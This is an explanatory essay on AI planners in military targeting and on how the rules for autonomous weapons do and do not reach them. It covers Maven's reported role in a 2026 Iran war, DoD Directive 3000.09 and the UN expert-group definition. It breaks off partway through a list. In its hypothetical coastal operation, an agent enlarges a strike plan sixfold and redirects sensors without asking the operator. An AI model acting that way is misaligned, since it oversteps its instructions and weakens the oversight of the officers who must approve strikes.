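# AI that plans military missions and the ethics of autonomous weapons

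## Weapons that select targets and AI that plans missions

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires on a match. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, listed early examples for the UN Human Rights Council. The US Phalanx gun detects, tracks and fires on missiles approaching a warship, and Israel's Harpy detects and destroys radar transmitters. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a person at a screen chooses the target and gives the command to fire. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*,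 point out that some classifications include landmines.

Armed forces now also use decision support systems, which give humans information, forecasts or recommendations but do not themselves apply force. The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with machine learning. Nadibaidze writes in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that Maven's present version merges many kinds of data in one interface and highlights potential targets.

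An AI planner is an AI system that turns a stated military aim into targets, tasks, timings and assignments across several units or weapons. Suppose a military staff wants to keep supplies from crossing a river to an enemy force for three days. The officers enter that aim, and the planner returns a list of two bridges, a fuel depot and a truck park, with a weapon and an hour for each. The officers read and approve the list, and pilots release every bomb. No autonomous weapon has taken part, but the planner proposed a target, the truck park, that nobody on the staff had thought of.

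### Where "select and engage" comes from

The public argument about military autonomy has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. Its present wording comes from two documents that appeared two days apart and described these weapons in nearly the same words. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic and published on 19 November, argued for a ban on weapons that could "select and engage targets without human intervention". The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), issued on 21 November, set rules for the department's own programs. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had announced a policy on such weapons before.

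Much of the wording reflects the armed drones of the time. Human Rights Watch noted that a person still made the final decision to fire, while military planning papers predicted that this person's role would shrink. The group sorted robotic weapons by what was left for the human to do. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it fires without any human involvement. The fear was that the last human act before the shot would disappear. "Select and engage" names the functions that would then pass to the machine. The phrase probably lasted in part because it describes what a weapon does, whatever technology is inside it.

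The definition spread quickly. In April 2013 Heyns described it as widely used and endorsed by both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots repeated it in a May press release, *UN* (2013), shortly before governments first debated the subject. That debate took place on 30 May, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the advocacy group Article 36. The discussion continued in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Many speakers there described the ability to select and engage a target as a mark of autonomy.

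*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve official definitions from states and international bodies. Two of them now read more like descriptions of a planning system than of a weapon. Canada's defense department wrote of systems that compose and choose among courses of action to accomplish goals, and Britain wrote of a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard objected that the British definition set an unusually high threshold. It required capacities that no AI system had or was likely to gain, so a promise not to build such weapons would have constrained very little. That objection was fair in 2022, but it also shows how firmly the discussion had focused on the moment of attack.

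This wording has hardly changed since. The Pentagon's reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but its glossary still defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) again described the problem as systems that select and engage targets. Later that month, the treaty's member states gave their expert group two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

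The habit of locating the moral problem of military autonomy in a weapon's selection and engagement of targets can be called the weapon-centered framing, and it has consequences for software. Under the 2012 directive a weapon system may find and track potential targets, cue them to an operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot. It remains merely "semi-autonomous" as long as a human selects the targets. The Department of Defense defined selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". On that wording the person who says yes has selected the target, whatever put it on the screen. Decision support systems have stayed off the formal agenda of the UN talks for much the same reason, as Nadibaidze explains: in theory, humans make the targeting decisions. (Which rules do reach such software is a separate matter.)

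### The targeting cycle

A military staff usually begins with an aim rather than a target. The targeting cycle is the process of moving from that aim to choosing targets, attacking them and assessing the result. Military doctrines divide this cycle in different ways, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases.

Commanders set the aims of the whole effort. In the river example, a commander decides that the enemy force must go without supplies, and for three days rather than ten. Autonomous weapons play no part in setting these aims. Planning software played little part as of June 2025, when Blanchard and Bruun judged its use for higher-order aims to be more aspiration than fact. They add that AI in wargaming may influence those aims indirectly.

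During target development, the staff identifies targets, draws up lists and picks the means of attack. A proposal to put a particular person or object on the list is called a target nomination. Planning software has its largest role at this stage, before autonomous weapons have any. Systems already in use reportedly flag people as potential targets because data on their daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target. Some commentators hope that software can also protect civilians, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure to improve estimates of collateral damage.

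In the execution phase, forces locate the particular target and attack it. Each application of force to one target is called an engagement. Autonomous weapons operate in this phase, where they search for, select and engage targets. Planning software can also be used here to track a moving target, show which weapons are available or compare courses of action when something changes. Blanchard and Bruun cite an Israeli system that reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen is at a given place.

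In the assessment phase, the staff checks whether the attack worked. If satellite pictures show trucks still crossing the second bridge, the bridge goes back on the list. Software can help estimate the damage. Blanchard and Bruun give autonomous weapons no part in this phase, although the US Navy says the Phalanx checks whether it has destroyed its target.

In practice, staffs go back to earlier phases, skip ahead and run several at once. The distinction between the two kinds of machine is also not always clear. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. The equipment is identical in both modes, so an assessor needs to know the settings and orders as well as the model.

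With an autonomous weapon, people make a general decision in advance, such as which types of target to attack, and the weapon applies it to particular objects. With an AI planner, software can instead supply the overall plan of attack, while people approve the particular strikes.

The early debate largely overlooked AI that plans missions for humans to carry out. Heyns assumed in 2013 that humans would stay in a "wider loop", setting the ultimate goals while autonomous weapons translated those goals into tasks and carried them out. An AI planner can instead do the translation at headquarters, well before the attack and for many weapons at once, and hand the tasks to human crews. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. If decision support software makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun observe, harm follows only when a human believes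 the output and acts on it. This is a safeguard in principle, but its value depends on how often the human would reject a mistaken output.

### Three legal rules and three objections

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an attack regardless of how the target was selected. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate.

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. An army truck carrying shells to the river is a lawful target, and a farmer's truck carrying grain along the same road is not.
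- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Killing forty bus passengers to delay one supply truck by an hour would break this rule.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take the feasible steps that would spare civilians. If the bridge is empty at three in the morning and the delay costs nothing, they should wait until then.

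Critics of autonomous weapons applied these rules to the machine in the field. Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot could tell a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant, since the difference lies in what the person intends. Heyns was less absolute. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. He also reported that some experts suggested having commanders judge proportionality, at least at first, while the weapons handled other parts of the analysis.

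That division looks less secure once planning software enters the earlier phases. Judging proportionality requires at least an impression of how much the bridge is worth and how many civilians will probably die. Heyns stressed that a target's value changes from moment to moment in a conflict and that the rule rests on human judgment. A commander may still do the weighing in the river operation, but if the software has already ranked the bridges and estimated the civilian deaths, he is weighing its rankings and estimates. Distinction also depends on the earlier phases. Target development determines whether the truck park is a military objective, and the pilot who arrives overhead can perhaps see that children are playing there but not who owns the trucks.

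Beyond the law, three objections to autonomous weapons recur:

- **Loss of dignity:** if a machine takes the decision to kill a person, it wrongs that person's dignity, as Taddeo and Blanchard summarize the view, however good the technology and even if the target is lawful.
- **Loss of control:** the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews puts it.
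- **Loss of responsibility:** a machine has no moral agency and cannot answer for a wrongful death, so, Heyns asks, who does?

Each of these objections is based on the assumption that a machine picks the target and no human intervenes before the attack, but in the river operation a human intervenes every time.

### Avoided or moved

When software chooses the plan and the targets and a human fires, the operation may avoid the problem raised by autonomous weapons, or it may only move the problem to an earlier phase of the cycle. The official who headed the US agency that runs Maven suggested the former when he called the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze replies, in effect, that the presence of a human does not guarantee human judgment. Neither statement can settle a particular case, because the room for judgment depends on how much people must review and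 how long they have. A staff with a week to study three options has far more room than an officer on a night shift who receives hundreds of targets.

Someone judging such an operation therefore needs to ask a series of questions about it. The factual questions come first, because the answers to the legal and moral ones depend on the facts.

1. What did the AI do in the operation, and in which phases?
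2. Which existing rules reach a system that did those things?
3. Which decision settled who would be struck, and who or what made it?
4. When a human approved a strike, was the approval a real decision?
5. Does the dignity objection still apply when a human fires?
6. Did humans control the plan, or only its individual strikes?
7. Could the commander properly leave it to software to work out what he intended?
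8. Who must answer for the harm, and how far up does the commander's responsibility reach?
9. Do the answers hold for a cyber or electronic operation, where people may die days later because the power failed?
10. What should new rules regulate: the weapon, the planner, or the human decisions around them?

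## Establishing what the AI did in an operation

An invented operation can show what there is to find out. An enemy force is firing missiles at passing ships from trucks hidden in a coastal district of about 300,000 people. A commander types an order to an AI planner: stop the launches within three days, with little civilian harm. By evening the planner returns two plans, one with 600 targets and one with 3,600. Under either plan, an officer must approve each target and a human crew must fire each weapon, so neither plan uses autonomous weapons.

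The planner did several jobs between the order and the two plans, and may have done some well and others badly. Software has done parts of this work for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always give the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often struggle to follow how these systems get from input to output.

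### From an order to a list of tasks

The work begins with data fusion, combining reports from many sources into one picture. A satellite picks up a truck in the coastal district at two in the morning, a drone films one an hour later, and an intercepted call mentions a delivery. The software has to estimate whether these reports concern one truck or three. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker shows 38. If the software treats these readings as two vehicles, it adds an enemy truck that does not exist to the picture.

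The planner nominates targets from this picture. It may recognize a launcher in a photograph, or it may take the address of a missile depot from a database that analysts filled years ago. Both entries look the same on a list, but the first is wrong if the software misidentified the object in the photograph, and the second is wrong if the depot has since closed. The planner also ranks the targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven, the US system, can list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and order them by strategic importance. Any such ranking depends on a measure of importance that somebody chose or the software inferred.

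According to Defense One (2026), a specialist in a US headquarters called a weaponeer then matches targets with the available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes. The plans staff turns the results into a war plan, and the operations staff writes the orders for the units that will carry it out. Maven speeds up at least some of these steps. Military Times reports that Maven recommends weapons and that its language model drafts a legal justification for each strike.

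The planner can also assemble targets, weapons and times into courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same aim. In the coastal operation, the smaller plan covers 600 targets: launchers, missile stores and command posts. The planner forecasts a 70 percent chance of stopping the launches in time and about 30 civilian deaths. The larger plan adds 3,000 more targets: road junctions, fuel stations, repair shops, phone masts, and people whose phone records link them to launch crews. For this plan, the planner forecasts a 90 percent chance and about 180 civilian deaths. Both forecasts use the same fused picture, so an error in it would affect both.

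Once the commander has chosen a plan, the software can write a task for each unit. In the coastal operation the tasks go to human crews, but software can also send them straight to machines. The US company Anduril sells a battle-management platform called Lattice. Davidovic, drawing on the company's own material, writes that Lattice can recommend sending a drone for a closer look and can turn a decision into tasks for any connected equipment, including autonomous weapons.

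### How a language-model agent works on a goal

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, including computer commands. An AI agent that runs on such a model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using software tools as it goes. In the coastal operation, the loop that Davidovic describes would run roughly like this:

1. The model receives the goal, here the commander's order, along with maps, intelligence reports and standing rules.
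2. It splits the goal into subtasks: find the launchers, find the missile stores, estimate how many civilians are nearby, choose weapons, set times.
3. It uses tools for each subtask. It queries a database, sends a reconnaissance drone over a valley and runs a program that calculates blast damage.
4. It checks the results against the goal. A simulation of a plan with 600 targets shows some launchers surviving and receiving new missiles by road.
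5. It revises the plan and repeats the loop. The next version adds road junctions and fuel stations, and after several rounds the plan has 3,600 targets.

The road junctions entered the plan because a simulation fell short of the goal, not because an officer asked for them. Only a log of the intermediate steps would show this. An assessor who has the final plan but no log cannot tell whether a given target came from a person, a database or a simulation.

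Programmers had to set the goals of earlier software in advance. They could set an alert for anything that crossed a perimeter, but a commander could not tell the system halfway through an operation that one of the trucks probably held a hostage and ask which one. An agent can accept that request in ordinary words and search all the sensor data for an answer. If the data are poor, it can redirect a sensor without asking the operator. This saves time, but it also lets the software influence what evidence people will later see.

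Davidovic describes what such agents could do with battlefield data. She thinks it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such uses, and she knows of no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language-model agent.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir, is already in wide use. Its sources include satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and drone video. Users can identify targets, compare possible responses and track the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning a detected threat into a set of options for a commander.

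The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) gave a House subcommittee an official figure in May, stating that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates that total to the one-month mark, which makes an average of about 430 a day. This is consistent with the 300 to 500 targets a day that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated after three weeks, according to Newsmax.

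All these figures count targets that were hit, and none shows how many the software proposed. "Enabled" could mean that Maven found a hidden launcher, or only that an officer used it to look up a well-known airfield. Press accounts can confuse targets proposed with targets hit. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) reports, from the Washington Post's unnamed sources, that Maven produced hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the war, with coordinates and a ranking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the language model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that may be the number of targets hit, credited to the model.

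Claims about speed need similar care. In the same statement to Congress, Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and that the time to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not say where either measurement starts and stops. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly accelerated the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, striking it and assessing the strike. A faster database search and a shorter legal review would both shorten that sequence, but with very different implications for civilians.

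The language model's role is the most disputed part of the record. Maven included Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes the common assumption that Claude was the main driver of US targeting. It argues that Maven was more important, and that even Maven is not best understood as an AI targeting system, because the organization around the technology matters as much as what the technology can do.

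These accounts are compatible if officers mostly used Claude to question Maven in ordinary language. An officer could ask for every missile battery in a province in order of importance and get a ranked target list, even if analysts had entered each battery years earlier. Newsmax names natural-language use as the capability Claude supplied. Still, "target identification" could cover much more than looking things up, and a ranking can determine which targets are attacked first even when it adds no new ones.

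Anthropic itself may not be able to establish what Claude did in an operation. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. He added that the use of Claude did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

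There is also some doubt about which model was running. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred federal agencies from further use of Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to remove it. In a later court filing, Stanley credited Maven with enabling the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and praised the efficiency gained from a government version of Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently. The filing was part of a lawsuit over gas turbines that xAI was allegedly running without permits, so it was not written to explain how the targeting worked. Investigators looking into a particular strike would need to know which model and version was in use that day.

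Test results could help to show how far the staff should have trusted the system. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures predate the version used in Iran, and they don't show how old the records in a target database were. A system's confidence score is no substitute for a test. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent.

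### What the Pentagon has announced

The Pentagon also uses AI agents, but the public evidence mostly concerns other work. Stanley told Congress that his department had deployed over 60,000 of them through its internal AI platform, for tasks such as searching the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. Army Cyber Command has agents for defensive and offensive work on computer networks. Its commander said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of this work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

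Agent Network is a project to build AI agents for planning attacks. The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, listed it in January 2026 among seven priority AI projects. The department's strategy, quoted by Davidovic, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department announced the launch on 25 June. Its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so the launch probably marked the start of a project, not the delivery of a finished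 system.

In the same announcement, the Department of War said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This assurance covers less than it appears to, because under the Pentagon's definition the officer who approves a target is the one who selects it. An agent could therefore find, rank and recommend all 3,600 targets in the coastal district without selecting any of them under that definition.

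Bloomberg reported, in an article that NDTV carried, that the Pentagon had revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, a human initiates the action in current practice.

In January the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for "orchestrators", programs that assign tasks to many autonomous vehicles at once. The unit wanted commanders to be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious, and maybe the only, way to do this. The Pentagon's interest in buying such a program is not evidence that one works in combat. If one did, it could turn a commander's sentence into orders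 for a hundred drones, with no human crew between the plan and the vehicles.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a headquarters for such forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026, but it does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the target for its initial capability is 1 October 2027 and that a new command of this type needs authorization from Congress. The approved mission, as quoted there, is about building and sustaining unmanned forces and does not mention planning software.

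### Questions about a particular operation

Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is hard to identify the precise role of such software in a given use of force without privileged access. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise says that the degree of human oversight over the AI functions in Iran is unclear. An assessor therefore needs records from inside the operation and should ask four groups of questions about them.

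- What went in? Which sensors and databases did the system use, and how old was each record? Did analysts know anything relevant that never reached it? How did the commander word the order, and what limits did the staff add?
- What did the system propose? Did it find new targets or sort ones that people had already entered? What alternatives did it discard along the way?
- What could it trigger? Could it only display a plan, or could it also redirect sensors, send orders to units or launch a weapon with no further human act?
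- What could people see and change? Did they see the evidence for a target, or only a name and a score? Could they delete a target, alter a limit or reject the whole plan, and how long would a new one have taken?

The data deserve particular attention because one fault can affect the whole list. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that design flaws can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thought the biggest risk was that no one would check the answer after a strike, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The assessor should also ask for the results of any such checks, since they may be the only evidence of how often the system was wrong.

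Suppose the records of the coastal operation are complete. The planner used satellite images less than a day old, but its population figures came from a six-year-old census. It converted "little civilian harm" into a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike, which it copied from an earlier operation, and it set no limit on the total. It could redirect reconnaissance drones by itself but could not release a weapon. Officers could open a file on each target, with images and a forecast of deaths, and could delete the target from the list. The reason for adding the road junctions was only in the log, which nobody had to read. The commander could have asked for a third plan with a limit on total deaths, which the planner would have needed about forty minutes to produce.

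## Checking which rules reach an AI planner

The planner in the coastal operation nominated 3,600 targets and could write the tasks for the crews, but it could not release a weapon. Governments have written their rules on autonomy mostly for weapons, so those rules don't cover a planner that only recommends targets. The older law of armed conflict regulates the people who plan attacks, so it covers the officers at headquarters no matter how much of the work they left to software.

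### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the latest public version of the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It applies to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, or "systems that are not weapon systems". The coastal planner belongs in the last group because it carries no munition and cannot fire one.

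The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Campaigners want something stronger, as NDTV points out. They demand meaningful human control, which means that humans direct the use of force closely enough for the outcome to reflect their judgment and responsibility.

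Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. They check how the weapon picks its targets, what risk it poses to everything else nearby, and whether the planning around it allows for human judgment. They review planning only when there is a weapon to approve, so an AI planner used at headquarters does not need their approval.

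The position changes if someone connects the planner to armed drones that attack whatever it assigns to them, with no operator in between. The planner and drones together then select and engage targets, so the combination arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The approval rules also cover modifications that turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one.

The directive treats a particular flotilla as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but a model of tank as only a type of target. This distinction is useful even where the directive does not apply. By this test, an officer who approves the nine trucks now parked in a quarry has selected targets, but one who approves "trucks of this model in the district" has not, because something else still has to pick out the trucks.

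The directive also restates five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. Their wording covers all the department's AI, not just weapons. One principle is that the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data sources. An assessor could reasonably apply this to the coastal operation, where the planner used a six-year-old census and nobody was required to read the log that explained the road junctions. But the approval procedure, which gives the directive most of its force, applies only to weapons.

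On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still argued that the definitions needed an update. A June copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023, and no later one appears to have become public. An assessor should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

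The update could extend the rules to AI planners. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The fact that this is a proposal suggests that the present definition excludes such software.

### The revised targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack, so an AI planner falls within its subject whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. The April 2026 revision foresees AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. According to NDTV, it also says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The revision warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

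Under a passage that matters more for an operation today, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool the staff uses. A plan sets priorities and timing, so on this wording the coastal commander is responsible for the order in which 3,600 targets came up for attack, even if he only accepted the planner's ranking.

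In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and gave the same assurance about target selection as the Agent Network announcement. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's passage on AI initiating actions is about the future. The response does not specify which decisions are critical. The commander's choice between the two plans would presumably count. It is much less clear that the planner's addition of road junctions after a simulation fell short would count, although it led to a plan six times as large.

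Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because the only edition available to the public is an outdated one from 2018.

### The UN definition and the two-year mandate

On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They reached the agreement in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The text lists elements for a possible future instrument, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations.

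The definition grew out of several drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft from December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) quotes the chair's draft of June 2026. Its definition is nearly the same and specifies that no "human operating the system" intervenes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the definition in the later draft report essential and urged states not to narrow it.

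On the final evening, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so the purpose the designers had in mind does not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

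The coastal planner is still outside this definition because it is not combined with a weapon and cannot engage anything. But the definition emphasizes capability, so if a planner could send armed drones to attack without an officer's approval, the planner and drones together would probably meet it, even if the staff had approved every target so far.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". If the people name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system still falls within the definition. This explanation was presumably written with weapons in mind, but a planner makes it harder to apply. If the planner lists 200 trucks, an officer approves the list in one step, and autonomous drones attack exactly those trucks, the officer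 has approved a specific group. Whether he has himself determined it depends on how much he looked at, and the chair's explanation does not settle how much is enough.

In November the convention's member states gave the group its two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. According to A News, the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They also have to work out which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate. As reported, the mandate covers weapons, so software that recommends targets to humans would be covered only if states chose to add it.

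### What it means to select a target

Nearly all these definitions depend on the word "select", whose meaning is disputed. Sari describes two readings. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. On the inclusive reading, selection covers both the operator's choice of the category and the weapon's discovery of the vehicle, so human and machine select together. On the narrow reading, selection covers just the weapon's part, which makes it fully automatic, but only because the definition ignores the operator's choice.

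Sari prefers to ask how the operator and the system divide the work. He argues that in military doctrine, a staff selects targets by applying one criterion after another to narrow a large pool of candidates, until it approves some for attack. He expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last steps of this process for the foreseeable future, because a weapon carries far less computing power than a headquarters can use.

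If that is right, a planner may do more of the selecting than an autonomous weapon does. In the coastal district, the planner narrowed a large number of buildings, vehicles and people to 3,600, and the officers made the final selection from those. An autonomous weapon that compares one truck with a stored description also makes only the final selection, yet the definitions cover the weapon and not the planner.

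The Pentagon's definitions are less clear than its assurances suggest about whether an AI planner selects targets. The 2012 definition of selection suggested that the human who approved a target was the one who selected it. The 2023 directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or specific group "for engagement". Read alone, that definition could cover a planner that puts a named fuel station on a strike list. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still leaves the decision to select with an operator, and officials who state that their AI does not select targets are relying on something like that definition.

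How "select" is read does not by itself bring an AI planner under the rules on autonomous weapons, because the definitions in those rules also require the system to engage the target. The reading matters most when someone uses the word to reassure people. An assessor who hears that the software did not select anything should ask which stage of narrowing down possible targets the speaker means.

### A system that changes category

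The Patriot air defense system can fall into different weapon categories depending on its setting. In manual mode, where an operator decides on each engagement, it behaves as a semi-autonomous weapon. In auto-fire mode, it fits the Pentagon's description of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, as long as the crew can stop it.

The rules differ in how they apply to a system with both manual and automatic modes. Directive 3000.09 would require a new system of this kind to go through the approvals for autonomous weapons, even if the crew meant to use it manually most of the time. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, not people. A system like Patriot would probably qualify in its usual role. The UN definition depends on capability, so on the chair's explanation a system with an automatic mode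 meets it even on a day when the crew fires manually. The law on precautions instead concerns what people did on the day, including whether an operator judged each target or an officer switched on auto-fire and left the rest to the machine.

Planning software can change category in the same way, but less visibly. An administrator might give the coastal planner permission to send tasks to armed drones, or remove the requirement that an officer confirm them. The screen could look the same afterwards. So an assessor needs records that include the permissions in force at the time and any others the staff could have switched on.

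### Anthropic's rule for its own model

Suppliers can also limit how their products are used. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven during the Iran war, fell out with the Pentagon over such a limit. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Yet commanders were reportedly using Claude to identify targets in Iran, and perhaps to rank them.

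Anthropic's rule, like the Pentagon's directive, covers only the weapon and the last decision before force is used. Amodei relies on that limit when he defends Claude's use in Iran.

If a model is too unreliable to attack by itself, which is the company's reason for the rule, it may also be too unreliable to rank targets for people who do not check the ranking. A human who can refuse is a safeguard that a fully autonomous weapon lacks, but the safeguard depends on how well that person checks. The company may still have good reason to apply its rule to the final decision. A supplier sees little of what happens inside a headquarters, so this may be one of the few points at which it can state a clear rule. But the rule covers only that supplier's product. The Pentagon can use another company's model, and it was already using a version of Grok.

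### Duties on those who plan or decide

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not mention the equipment they use. The law binds people and states, so an AI planner cannot owe these duties, but the officers who use it and the commander who chooses the plan do.

This is why the article covers more than the rules on autonomous weapons do. It applies from the planning stage, before anyone has assigned a weapon, whether people or software drew up the list. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

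The duty is to do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. Sari breaks it into four parts, and the coastal list shows what each would involve:

- **Gathering information:** the staff needs evidence about the missile depot, such as recent images of vehicles arriving there.
- **Assessing reliability:** someone has to consider whether the database entry for the depot is still correct and whether two reports of a truck came from the same faulty sensor.
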